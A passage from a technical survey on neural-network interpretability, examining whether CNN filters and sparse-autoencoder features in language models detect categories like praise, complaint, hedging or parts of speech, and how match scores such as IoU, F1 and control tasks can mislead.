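| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 |
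| 'm really upset | 2.59 | 1.86 | −1.14 | 3.31 |
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| is not good | 2.30 | −3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| is probably good | 2.30 | −1.66 | 2.80 | 3.44 |

Replacing "really" with "not" lowers the n-gram's score by 5.26. Removing "really" accounts for 1.86 of the drop, and adding "not" accounts for the other 3.40. A neutral middle word, scoring zero, would give the n-gram a score of 7.64. The word "pleased" contributes as much as before, but "not" has a negative score, so the filter does more than detect favourable words.

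"'m really upset" fails for a different reason: it lacks "pleased". All the one-word changes that the paper lists for this filter are below its threshold. The highest of them, "not very satisfied", scores 4.66, so the threshold must be higher than that. Without the −1.14 for "upset", the n-gram would score 4.45 and still fail. Jacovi and colleagues are more interested in n-grams that would pass if one ignored their negative slot scores.

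The row for "is probably good" matters most for phrase categories. The phrase is hedged praise, which counts as praise under the rule in the previous section, but the filter penalizes "probably" by 1.66, close to the 1.88 penalty for "no" in "is no good". It also penalizes "only". The filter seems to respond to praise without reservations, although a few n-grams are weak evidence for that. Testing it only on emphatic praise would overstate how well it detects praise.

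The penalty also applies only inside the filter's window, so the filter would score "been very pleased" the same after "I have not" as in a positive review. An n-gram that scores low does not count as evidence for the other class, because the maximum then comes from the next-best n-gram in the text.

### How many filters are mixed

Jacovi and colleagues write that a single filter "can, and often does" detect several distinct families. The Yelp filter supports "can", at least for families defined by slot scores, and one clear exception is enough to refute the view that every filter detects a single family. The paper doesn't support "often", because it doesn't count how many filters detect several families. It prints the top n-grams of nine electronics filters, the clusters of one Yelp filter and the one-word changes for one filter. These examples don't show whether most filters are mixed.

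Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had people examine all 30 filters in a Yelp sentiment network, which they had deliberately trained on only 500 reviews so that some filters would be bad. For each filter, ten crowd workers saw a cloud of the n-grams it had selected and judged whether the cloud was mostly or partly positive, mostly or partly negative, or neither. Their answers matched how the model used some filters but not others. For instance, some workers judged one cloud positive, although its filter had a larger output weight for negative (0.385) than for positive (0.209). Since the workers judged only polarity, they could still have rated a filter that mixed praise with children's ages as "mostly positive".

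Single neurons in transformers raise the same problem. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, listed the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 with the strongest activations on positive IMDB movie reviews, and did the same for negative ones. The two lists overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Haider and colleagues take this as a sign of polysemantic neurons. But a neuron that is strongly active on all text would be on both lists without responding specifically to either kind of review.

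They also observed that, in many neurons, different classes of text tend to fall in different ranges of activation. For one neuron in a Llama model, texts near the middle of a range were science and technology news, while those near the upper edge also included business news. If praise and complaint fell in different ranges like this, a single threshold would be the wrong way to define a firing set. The one-layer CNN avoids this problem because each filter's contribution to the labels rises or falls steadily with its pooled value.

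### Repeating a phrase to see how a unit responds

Jacovi and colleagues started from fixed-length n-grams, but many phrases have other lengths. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) used a grammatical parser to find candidate phrases. They studied deeper CNNs that read text character by character. Three of these classified text, by polarity in Yelp, topic in AG News and entity type in DBpedia (an encyclopedic database), and the other four were translation models. A "unit" in their paper is one channel of a layer. Its activation on a sentence is the average over all positions, whereas Jacovi's networks took the maximum.

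For each unit, they found the ten training sentences with the highest activation and parsed them into candidate concepts. "John hit the balls" yields each of its words, the phrases "the balls" and "hit the balls", and the whole sentence. They also split words into parts, such as "ball" and "s". They then repeated each candidate until it was as long as an average training sentence ("the ball the ball the ball …") and fed the repeated text to the network. The unit's activation on this text is its *degree of alignment* with the candidate. They kept the three candidates with the highest alignment as the unit's concepts.

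The repetition looks odd, but they had tried more natural measures and rejected each of them for a bias.

One measure was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a candidate occurs in the top sentences with how often it occurs overall. Suppose "absolute worst place" occurs in one of 100,000 sentences, and that sentence is among a unit's top ten. Its rate in the top ten is 0.1, which is 10,000 times its overall rate. A word like "worst" might occur in five of the top ten and in 1% of all sentences, a rate only 50 times higher. The measure would rank the phrase above the word, although the word accounts for far more of the top sentences.

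Another method was to blank out the candidate and measure how far the activation drops. This favours "hit the ball" over "hit", because removing the phrase also removes the word. Comparing natural sentences with and without the candidate again favours rare phrases, because a phrase that occurs in a single high-scoring sentence gets credit for that sentence's activation. Feeding in each candidate only once tends to favour longer candidates, because they contain more signal. Repeating every candidate to the same length removes this advantage.

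To check the result, Na and colleagues defined *selectivity*:

$$\mathrm{Sel}_u=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\max_{s} a_u(s)-\min_{s} a_u(s)}$$

Here $a_u(s)$ is the unit's activation on training sentence $s$, and $\mu_-$ is its average activation on sentences that contain none of the unit's three concepts. They computed $\mu_+$ on four sets of text in turn: the repeated concepts, each concept once on its own, training sentences that contain a concept, and random training sentences. If a unit's activations range from 0 to 2 and average 1.1 on sentences with a concept and 0.5 on sentences without, its selectivity is 0.3.

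On every dataset, mean selectivity was highest for repeated concepts and lowest, near zero, for random sentences, with the other two sets in between. The high value for repeated concepts is weak evidence, because Na and colleagues chose the concepts for their high activation on repeated text. The training sentences that contain a concept are better evidence, because people wrote them. However, the problem with rare phrases, which led Na and colleagues to reject this comparison as a measure of alignment, could also bias selectivity upward here.

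Some of the units look like linguistic categories. In a translation network, one unit's concepts were "what", "who" and "where", and another's were "sure", "know" and "aware". A third had "should", "would", "not" and "can". Writers use some of these words to hedge, but the unit's top sentences include "Europe cannot and must not tolerate this", which is the opposite of hedging.

For the Yelp model, common concepts included "worst", "2 stars" and "awful". One unit in the same kind of network had the concepts "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place", each of which appeared only once among the top sentences. Na and colleagues think such units respond to something more abstract, such as negativity, which their method captures only indirectly. "Very disappointing" would also suit a complaint detector, since it implies an expectation, and this evidence doesn't show whether the units detect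 negativity or complaints.

### Does repeated text mislead?

In an appendix, Na and colleagues call a unit "interpretable" if at least one repeated concept activates it more than any training sentence does. They report that more than 90% of units meet this condition, in every layer and on every dataset. The strongest repeated text therefore pushes these units outside the range of activations seen in training. Jacovi's filters gave "crt" a high score for no reason in the same situation, so these units may also respond to repeated text for no reason.

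Units that detect nothing in particular would also be expected to produce a result like this. Suppose each word adds a fixed amount to a unit's activation, whatever its neighbours are. If the words in "the worst place ever" add 0, 4, 1 and 1, the sentence's activation, averaged over positions, is 1.5, while "worst worst worst worst" gets 4. An average can't exceed its largest term, so repeating the word that adds the most in the top sentence will always at least match that sentence's activation. Under this assumption, practically every unit would count as interpretable, even with random weights. Deep networks respond to combinations of words, so the argument holds only roughly for them. A comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the 90% this effect explains, but Na and colleagues compared their concepts only with random sentences.

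If a unit really detects a word, testing it on repeated text unlike ordinary sentences does no harm. A unit that responds to "worst" should respond more to a text made of nothing else. The method is probably reliable for single words with a fixed meaning and least reliable for words that depend on their surroundings. For example, "might might might" contains no claim to hedge, and repeating "not good" also produces "good not". Degree of alignment is a good way to get candidate labels for a unit, but someone still has to test those labels on ordinary sentences.

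Na and colleagues also asked why some concepts have many units and others have none. In the last layer of the AG News model, the number of units aligned with a concept had a correlation of 0.732 with the concept's frequency in the training text, and 0.492 with its effect on the loss, which is the error that training minimises. They measured this effect by replacing the concept with meaningless characters. (Their printed formula subtracts the loss after the replacement from the loss before it, which would make important concepts negative. The text makes clear that they mean the opposite.)

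AG News is a topic dataset with four labels (world, sports, business, and science and technology), so these two correlations are not about sentiment. The paper describes similar relationships on the other datasets, including Yelp. The method itself partly produces both correlations. A frequent word is more likely to appear in any unit's top ten sentences, and so to become a candidate. The effect on the loss also rises with frequency, because it is averaged over all training sentences and is zero for those without the concept.

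If both relationships hold for sentiment, they give opposite predictions for hedging, because words like "would" and "might" are common in reviews but do little to separate positive reviews from negative ones. They give a clearer prediction for "worst", which is common and useful for separating them.

### Rewriting filters as word rules

If filters are phrase detectors, replacing them with explicit lists of phrases should give the same predictions. Libovický (2019) tried this in *Neural Networks as Explicit Word-Based Rules*, using CNNs with 500 filters for each width, trained on IMDB movie reviews.

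He listed the highest-scoring words for each slot of a filter. A filter of width one becomes a rule that is satisfied if the review contains any word on its list. For wider filters, he tried two versions. In the "and" version, the review must contain an n-gram with a word from every slot's list, in order. In the "or" version, one word from any list is enough. Each satisfied rule counts for the class that the filter's output weight favours, and the class with more satisfied rules is the prediction. In a second experiment, he trained a new linear classifier on the rules' yes-or-no outputs. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

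| Widest filter | CNN | "And" rules | "Or" rules | New classifier on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 83.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 86.2 |
| 2 words | 85.9 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 86.2 |
| 3 words | 87.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 |
| 4 words | 87.7 | 81.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |
| 5 words | 87.8 | 82.0 | 81.6 | 85.9 |

For single words, the rules nearly match the network. Wider filters improve the network by 4.4 points but make the rules slightly worse, so at five words the better rules are 5.8 points behind. Libovický concludes that neither reading of the wider filters is entirely correct. He also writes that the new classifier fully recovers the model's performance. It does so for filters up to two words wide, but falls 1.9 points short for the widest filters. Because the classifier has its own weights, its accuracy shows that the extracted words carry most of the information about polarity, but it doesn't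 show that the network combines them as the classifier does.

The work on slots suggests why the wider rules fail. One filter of width three had "yawn", "incoherent" and "ludicrous" for the first slot, "disappointing", "acquit" and "appalled" for the second, and "heather", "boredom" and "pasolini" for the third. The "and" version therefore matches only phrases like "yawn acquit pasolini", which no reviewer writes. This is the same mistake that produced "saves delight invaluable". The "or" version ignores word order, and neither version lists the words that lower a filter's score, so a "not" in the middle of an n-gram cannot prevent a match.

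About 60% of the extracted words were in a standard list of positive and negative words, and for more than 99% of these, the filter's output weight had the right sign. The networks clearly learned a large evaluative vocabulary. But as the filters got wider, names rose from 1.1% to 8.5% of the extracted words. A director's name may predict the label, but it doesn't express praise or complaint.

### Filters checked against known phrases

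In most sentiment data, nobody knows which phrases caused the label. Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, studied a case where those phrases are known. They used 28,386 Chinese social media posts about COVID and a content filter from Baidu. The filter gives a post a censorship probability of 1 only if the post contains a blacklisted phrase, and it reports the phrase. The researchers trained a CNN to predict this outcome without showing it the blacklist, and added a penalty to discourage convolutional filters with similar activations.

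The network was 87% accurate, and the top n-grams of its filters pointed to five of the most common blacklisted phrases. A simpler model based on n-gram counts found three. Despite the penalty, several filters had learned the same phrases. So filters can recover phrases that determine a label, at least if the phrases are fixed strings, but the wording of praise and complaint varies much more.

Ayers and colleagues also tried the method on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where the network had to predict whether the company would respond in time. It was 76% accurate on data in which about 75% of the responses were timely, so it had not learned much. They read each filter's top phrases and named the filters by hand. They named one filter "use of contractions" because its phrases include "'ve asked multiple times", "'t able to receive" and "'t received any legal". The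 name fits, but all three phrases also describe a customer who did not get what they expected, as complaints generally do. They had no independent judges evaluate the names, and they list such an evaluation as future work.

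## Scoring how well a detector matches a category

The filter that Ayers and colleagues named "use of contractions" could also be a filter for complaints. To choose between the two names, researchers could have annotators label a sample of phrases for both categories, then measure how much each category overlaps with the phrases that make the filter fire. Several measures of overlap exist, and the same detector can score well on one and badly on another.

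### Precision, recall and overlap

Suppose annotators label 10,000 phrases and mark 500 as praise. A detector fires on 800 phrases, of which 400 are praise. It misses the other 100 praise phrases and correctly does not fire on the remaining 9,100.

*Precision* is the share of the firing set that belongs to the category, here 400/800 = 0.50. Only 5% of the corpus is praise, so a precision of 0.50 means praise is ten times as common in the firing set as in the corpus. *Recall* is the share of the category that makes the detector fire, here 400/500 = 0.80.

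F1 and *intersection over union* (IoU) each combine the two kinds of error in one number. For a firing set $A$ and a category $C$,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|A\cap C|}{|A|+|C|},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. IoU is the number of phrases in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In the example, F1 is 800/1,300 = 0.62 and IoU is 400/900 = 0.44. Because $F_1=2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, the two measures always rank detectors in the same order, but IoU is lower unless the match is perfect or there is no overlap. Plain accuracy is useless here because this detector and one that never fires both classify 95% of the phrases correctly.

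All of these numbers except the size of the category depend on the threshold. The same detector might give the following results at four thresholds, from strict to loose.

| Phrases that fire | Of these, praise | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 250 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 800 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 | 475 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

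Lowering the threshold can only raise recall, and it usually lowers precision. Someone who reads only the top-ranked examples is in effect using the threshold in the first row or a stricter one, and would conclude that the detector responds almost only to praise.

*Average precision* does not require a threshold. It is the mean of the precisions at the rank of each praise phrase, when all phrases are ranked by activation. If three of six phrases are praise and they rank 1st, 2nd and 4th, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average precision is 0.92. In a large corpus where 5% of phrases are praise, a random ranking would score about 0.05.

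A more lenient score is the probability that a random phrase from the category has a higher activation than a random phrase from outside it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) reports values between 73% and 98% for ordinary SAEs on six models. Each concept was a word in a grammatical role, such as "actor" as the subject. Such scores can be misleading for rare categories. Suppose a typical praise phrase outranks 95% of the 9,500 phrases that aren't praise. Then 475 of those phrases still rank above it, almost as many as there are praise phrases in the corpus.

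### Which scores expose a bad label

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures on neurons paired with a suitable concept. They deleted half of the concept's labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. Separately, they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones to imitate one that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases.

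In the worked example, deleting half of the praise labels leaves about 250, of which 200 are in the firing set. Recall stays at 0.80, but IoU falls to 0.24. Adding 500 random labels to the full set of praise labels instead puts about 21 more labels in the firing set. Precision rises slightly to 0.53, even though the description is much worse, and IoU falls to 0.31.

The experiments gave the same result. Precision never fell when the researchers added labels, and recall fell for only 46% of neurons when they deleted labels. The paper swaps these two names because it treats the description as a prediction of the activation. F1, IoU, the area under the precision-recall curve (which average precision estimates), Pearson correlation and cosine similarity passed both checks. The more lenient ranking score fell for only 53% of neurons after deletion.

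This is a problem for the common practice of asking people whether a label fits a detector's top examples, since that measures only precision. It also affects the popular shortcut of computing a correlation on a sample that is half top examples and half random text. Correlation passed on uniformly sampled data but failed on these mixed samples.

Oikarinen and colleagues also ranked the measures by how reliably they scored correct labels above incorrect ones, using mostly neurons whose function was known. Correlation ranked first, and the area under the precision-recall curve did better than F1 and IoU. They suggest that applying a threshold discards useful information and that no single threshold rule suits every neuron.

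### What counts as a match in Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues made IoU a standard score for single units. They studied image networks, using images in which annotators had marked the regions showing each concept, such as a lamp or a wheel. They set each unit's threshold so that the unit fired on 0.5% of image positions, then calculated its IoU with every concept. They counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if that IoU exceeded 0.04.

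That cut-off is low, partly because the threshold is so strict. In the phrase example, the top 0.5% would be 50 phrases. Even if all of them were praise, the IoU would be only 50/500 = 0.10. With 22 praise phrases among the 50, the detector would pass while missing more than 95% of the praise. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even so, in the network Bau and colleagues considered most interpretable, only a small fraction of units exceeded 0.04 for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts had a matching unit.

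The matches depend on the choice of units. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to one layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contained the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

A low score can also mean that the concept list is incomplete. If annotators label reviews only for praise, complaint and hedging, an accurate detector of thanks will look like a poor detector of praise.

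### Combining categories with AND, OR and NOT

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a detector with a logical formula instead of a single concept. Suppose the corpus contains 350 expressions of thanks, which include 300 of the 400 non-praise phrases in the worked example. The formula "praise OR thanks" then covers 850 phrases and shares 700 with the firing set, which raises the IoU from 0.44 to 0.74. If the 100 missed praise phrases are the only hedged praise, "(praise AND NOT hedge) OR thanks" reaches 0.82. This formula would show that the detector responds to praise and thanks but excludes hedged praise, much like the filter that penalised "probably".

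To find such formulas, Mu and Andreas start with single concepts, keep the ten best by IoU, extend each by one more concept, and repeat. This search can miss the best formula, because a good long formula may start with a short one that scores too low to be kept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) reports that an exhaustive search in their setting would take $2.8\times10^{14}$ operations.

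In an image network, formulas of up to ten concepts raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. One unit's best single label was "bullring", but it responded to sports fields in general, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17. Some improvement is expected because longer formulas have more freedom to fit the firing set. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

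Mu and Andreas also studied a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their concepts were mainly individual words and parts of speech. One neuron that counted towards "contradiction" responded mainly to "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping" in the second sentence. The better a formula matched a neuron, the less accurate the network was on inputs that activated that neuron (a correlation of −0.60). The correlation in the image network was positive (0.31). They explain the difference by noting that simple word rules are too shallow for the language task. A sentiment detector with a high IoU could likewise match a shortcut rather than praise as a linguist would define it.

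### Splitting and absorption

A category can also be spread over several sparse features. Suppose an SAE has four praise features, no two of which fire on the same phrase. Each fires on 110 phrases, 100 of them praise, and has an IoU of 0.20 with praise. Together they fire on 440 phrases, 400 of them praise, for an IoU of 0.74. Scoring features one at a time would suggest that the SAE had no good match for praise.

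Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this *splitting* in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using an unambiguous category, the first letter of a word. One SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B split the category "starts with L" into a feature for lowercase "l" and one for uppercase "L". To detect such cases, the researchers trained probes on the best one, two, three or more features and counted a split whenever an additional feature raised F1 by more than 0.03.

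*Absorption* is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that identified words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead, and its direction included a component for starting with S. When the researchers removed that component, switching off the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to identify the word's first letter.

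Training favours this because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{t}$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", and let the activation for the word "short" be $\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t}$. Two features, each with activation 1, reconstruct it exactly at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature with the direction $(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t})/\sqrt{2}$ also reconstructs it exactly, with activation $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The "starts with S" feature can then stay at zero. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with four concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only together with another, the feature for the broader concept fired only when the narrower one was absent.

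To estimate how common absorption is, they looked for words on which a probe gave the right letter but no feature for that letter fired. They counted a word as a case of absorption if a single other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed partly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe got right. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The true rates are probably higher, because the count excludes cases where several features share the absorption or where a feature for the letter still fires weakly.

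Absorption lowers recall without harming precision, so a detector's top examples still look perfect. Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in very sparse SAEs, and the reverse in less sparse ones. No SAE matched the F1 score of a probe on the full activations.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, found two features close to praise in a model that represents whole sentences as vectors. The features are labeled "Critical Reception of Media" and "Music Critical Reception". They seem to be split by topic, although the examples for the media feature include an album. A language model wrote the media label from that feature's ten most activating sentences, while the music label is a human interpretation. The paper does not report recall for either feature. Neither seems to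 be a praise detector, since the examples include mixed reviews and a film with "overwhelming negative reviews".

### Parts of speech in Llama-3-8B

The most detailed test of whether sparse features match linguistic categories uses parts of speech. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (September 2026), Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues used an SAE with 131,072 features, trained on a late layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B. They ran the model on GUM, a corpus of 252,284 words and punctuation marks from many genres, each labeled with one of 17 part-of-speech tags.

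For each tag, they trained a probe on the feature activations to separate that part of speech from everything else. They ranked the features by their positive weights in the probe and calculated how many they needed to cover the category. If $T_c$ is the set of words with tag $c$, $L_c^{(k)}$ the top $k$ features, and $a_\ell(t)$ the activation of feature $\ell$ on word $t$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_c(k)=\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t\in T_c}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,\ell\in L_c^{(k)}:a_\ell(t)>0\big].$$

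Coverage is the recall of the whole group, which fires if any of its features fires. The researchers used the smallest $k$ with a coverage of at least 95%. The table gives these values of $k$, calculated from percentages in the paper, and the coverage on held-out text. The last column is the average number of the 17 groups that fire on a word of that type. It is calculated from the paper's distinctiveness score, which is a group's coverage of its own category divided by this number.

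| Part of speech | Features needed | Held-out coverage | Groups that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction | 4 | 0.98 | 3.7 |
| Punctuation | 7 | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Particle | 8 | 0.99 | 3.1 |
| Determiner | 11 | 0.98 | 2.8 |
| Numeral | 12 | 0.99 | 2.9 |
| Adposition (such as "of") | 16 | 0.98 | 2.8 |
| Subordinating conjunction | 17 | 0.98 | 4.4 |
| Pronoun | 20 | 0.97 | 4.3 |
| Symbol | 26 | 0.89 | 3.0 |
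| Auxiliary | 28 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| Noun | 34 | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Interjection | 38 | 0.92 | 9.9 |
| Verb | 52 | 0.95 | 3.1 |
| Proper noun | 60 | 0.97 | 3.6 |
| Adverb | 72 | 0.96 | 4.4 |
| Adjective | 81 | 0.94 | 3.1 |
| Other | 82 | 0.73 | 6.0 |

Together the groups contain 498 features, 12% of which belong to more than one group. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that a part of speech corresponds to a compact group of features rather than a single one. The counts are upper limits, because a different choice of features might reach 95% with fewer. The counts also depend on the layer. From an early layer to the late one, the number of features needed fell from 71 to 16 for adpositions and rose from 12 to 34 for nouns, although the total stayed near 500.

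Coverage on held-out text was high for nearly all categories, so the groups are not just a product of the text used to select them. But many groups also fire on words outside their own category. An average noun activates almost two groups besides the noun group, and an average interjection activates about nine besides its own. Some of this overlap is linguistically reasonable, since "drink" can be a noun or a verb and "after" can be a preposition or a conjunction.

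The same weakness was worse on short test sentences such as "I see the dog", where average recall was 0.94 but precision was only 0.19. This was partly because some features fired on whatever word came first. When the researchers put "1." in front of a sentence, these features fired on the number instead of "I".

The 498 features do contain most of the information about parts of speech. A classifier that used only these features tagged 87% of words correctly in cross-validation, compared with 92% for one that used the layer's original activations. Replacing half of the 498 with random features reduced accuracy to 69%. A classifier can compare activation strengths across groups, so it can pick out the right category even when several groups fire.

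A small group of detectors does not necessarily indicate an abstract category. English has few coordinating conjunctions, for example, so separate detectors for "and", "or" and "but" would cover most of them. Bondielli and colleagues therefore attribute the differences in group size mainly to how varied each category's words are.

### Why praise and hedging are harder

Parts of speech are easier to score than praise or hedging. Every word in the corpus has exactly one part-of-speech tag, so the researchers know which group each word should activate. Praise can extend over a whole phrase, which can also be hedged. Many parts of speech also have a short, nearly fixed list of words, but praise does not, and typical hedging cues do not always express doubt. Even among parts of speech, adjectives and adverbs, which carry much of the evaluation in reviews, needed some of the largest groups.

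Disagreement about labels also makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of the 10,000 phrases, at the same rate inside and outside the category. They would miss 10 of the 500 praise phrases and wrongly mark 190 others. Two such annotators, erring independently, would have a kappa of about 0.69, just below Wang and colleagues' threshold. A detector that fired on exactly the 500 true praise phrases would have a recall of only 0.72 and an IoU of 0.71 against one annotator's labels. Nobody could therefore tell from a score of 0.7 alone whether a detector was perfect.

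### Do sparse features form hierarchies?

If an SAE splits complaint into features for battery trouble, late deliveries and so on, one might hope to find a general complaint feature above them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out what such a hierarchy requires. A child feature should be more specific than its parent, and features under the same parent should be related. When the child fires, the parent should usually fire too, and on average at least as strongly.

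One study compared six kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) using only image data, so its results are indirect evidence about language. It linked features mostly by how often one fires when another does. In a standard SAE, sensible groupings covered about a third of the features, but most hierarchies had only two levels. Only one design, which trains the SAE to work at several levels of sparsity at once, regularly produced deeper hierarchies. Another design built in a hierarchy. Its parent and child features fired together, but the children were generally no more specific than their parents.

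Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption, in which the broader feature still fires, but more weakly as the narrower one fires more strongly. If this happens with complaints, an obvious complaint about the battery could activate the general complaint feature only weakly. A strict threshold would then exclude the complaint, and its low rank would reduce average precision.

Some of the hierarchies were based on vocabulary. In an SAE trained on CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions, one parent feature grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, apparently because of the word "pool".

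## Ruling out matches caused by polarity, vocabulary or chance

A detector can score well as a match for praise, complaint or hedging without detecting the category itself. It may have scored highest among thousands of candidates by chance, or it may respond to polarity or to one word that often goes with the category. For example, a sparse feature that groups swimming pools with billiards tables because of the word "pool" would look like a swimming-pool detector in any corpus that never mentions billiards. Researchers can look for signs of each kind of false match.

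### Polarity

In the worked example of 10,000 phrases, praise was ten times as common in the detector's firing set as in the corpus. Suppose 2,000 of the phrases are positive, including all 500 praise phrases, and the detector fires only on positive phrases. Praise then makes up 25% of the positive phrases, so it is only twice as common in the firing set as among positive phrases. Polarity alone accounts for the remaining factor of five.

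Compare this with a detector that fires on every positive phrase and on nothing else.

| Match with praise | Detector in the example | Detector for positive polarity |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| IoU | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Correlation, all phrases | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Correlation, positive phrases only | 0.47 | none |

The last row shows that the polarity detector fires on every positive phrase, so its firing can't distinguish praise from other positive phrases. Someone searching a sentiment model for a praise detector could still easily mistake it for one, because it has perfect recall and its IoU is six times the cut-off that Bau and colleagues used for image networks.

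Controlling for polarity therefore means scoring the match for praise only among positive phrases, for complaint only among negative phrases, and for hedging in each group separately.

Splitting the phrases into two groups may not be enough, because praise is often more strongly positive than other positive phrases. For example, "the best phone of the year" is more positive than "comes with a spare battery". With a high threshold, a detector that tracked how positive a phrase is would fire mostly on praise, even within the positive group. To rule this out, annotators can rate how positive each phrase is, and researchers can compare praise with other phrases that are equally positive.

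### A detector for the word "great"

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 phrases contain "great", and 240 of these are praise. A detector that fires only on that word has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.48. Its F1 is 0.60 and its IoU is 0.43, almost the same as the example detector's 0.62 and 0.44. If all 300 phrases are positive, it also does better than the example detector on the polarity control, with a correlation of 0.53 among positive phrases.

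The detector fires on none of the 260 praise phrases that lack the word "great", which suggests that it detects the word rather than praise. To check for this, researchers can list the words that a detector's top examples share, then test it on praise that contains none of them and on phrases that contain them without being praise, such as "they said it would be great". A praise detector should fire on the first set and stay inactive on the second.

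This is harder for a probe, or for a large group of features, because it can respond to thousands of words at once. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve by memorising words. They studied ELMo, a language model older than BERT, with probes that assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "great" might be labelled a preposition in every sentence. These labels follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and remembering its tag.

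They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task (Na and colleagues' selectivity for CNN units is a different quantity). A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was 97.3% accurate on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy on real tags is weak evidence that the model encodes grammar, because the probe could learn nearly any assignment of tags to words. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered real accuracy by 0.1 points.

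*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but describes them more loosely as random labels for inputs. The difference matters for phrases. If every phrase gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new phrases, so control accuracy on a test set will be near chance. To measure memorised vocabulary, the random labels must be assigned to something that recurs across phrases. One could give each evaluative word a random "praise" or "not praise" label, then give each phrase the label of its evaluative word.

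Two later papers criticize the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task removes all ambiguity, which makes it unlike natural language. A lookup table with no learned parameters would solve the task for every word seen in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe. Replacing the language model with a random one substantially lowered control accuracy for all three probing methods tested, so control accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can read a word's identity from the activations. Hewitt and Liang had seen something similar in ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real task than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Someone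 worried about a "great" detector can still use selectivity, as long as they don't treat it as a property of the probe alone.

A good result on a control task can still leave vocabulary as an explanation. Bondielli and colleagues trained a part-of-speech probe on sparse features and got an accuracy of 0.88 with real labels and 0.54 with random ones. They conclude that word identity plays a minor role. But they also trained a probe on the model's word embeddings, before any layer had mixed in information from neighbouring words, and it too reached 0.88. Embeddings place similar words close together, so a probe can learn that a region of the space holds mostly adjectives without memorising each one. The random-label control therefore rules out pure memorisation, but not a probe that ignores context. Testing for that requires the embedding baseline, or phrases in which the same word belongs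 to the category in one context and not in another.

### The best of 73,728 detectors

When many detectors are searched for a match and the labeled sample is small, some will score well by chance. Suppose annotators have labeled 100 phrases, 5 of them praise, and each detector fires on 5 phrases picked at random. A given detector has a probability of about 0.0006 of firing on at least three of the praise phrases. In a sparse autoencoder with 73,728 features, about 44 would do so, each with an F1 of at least 0.60.

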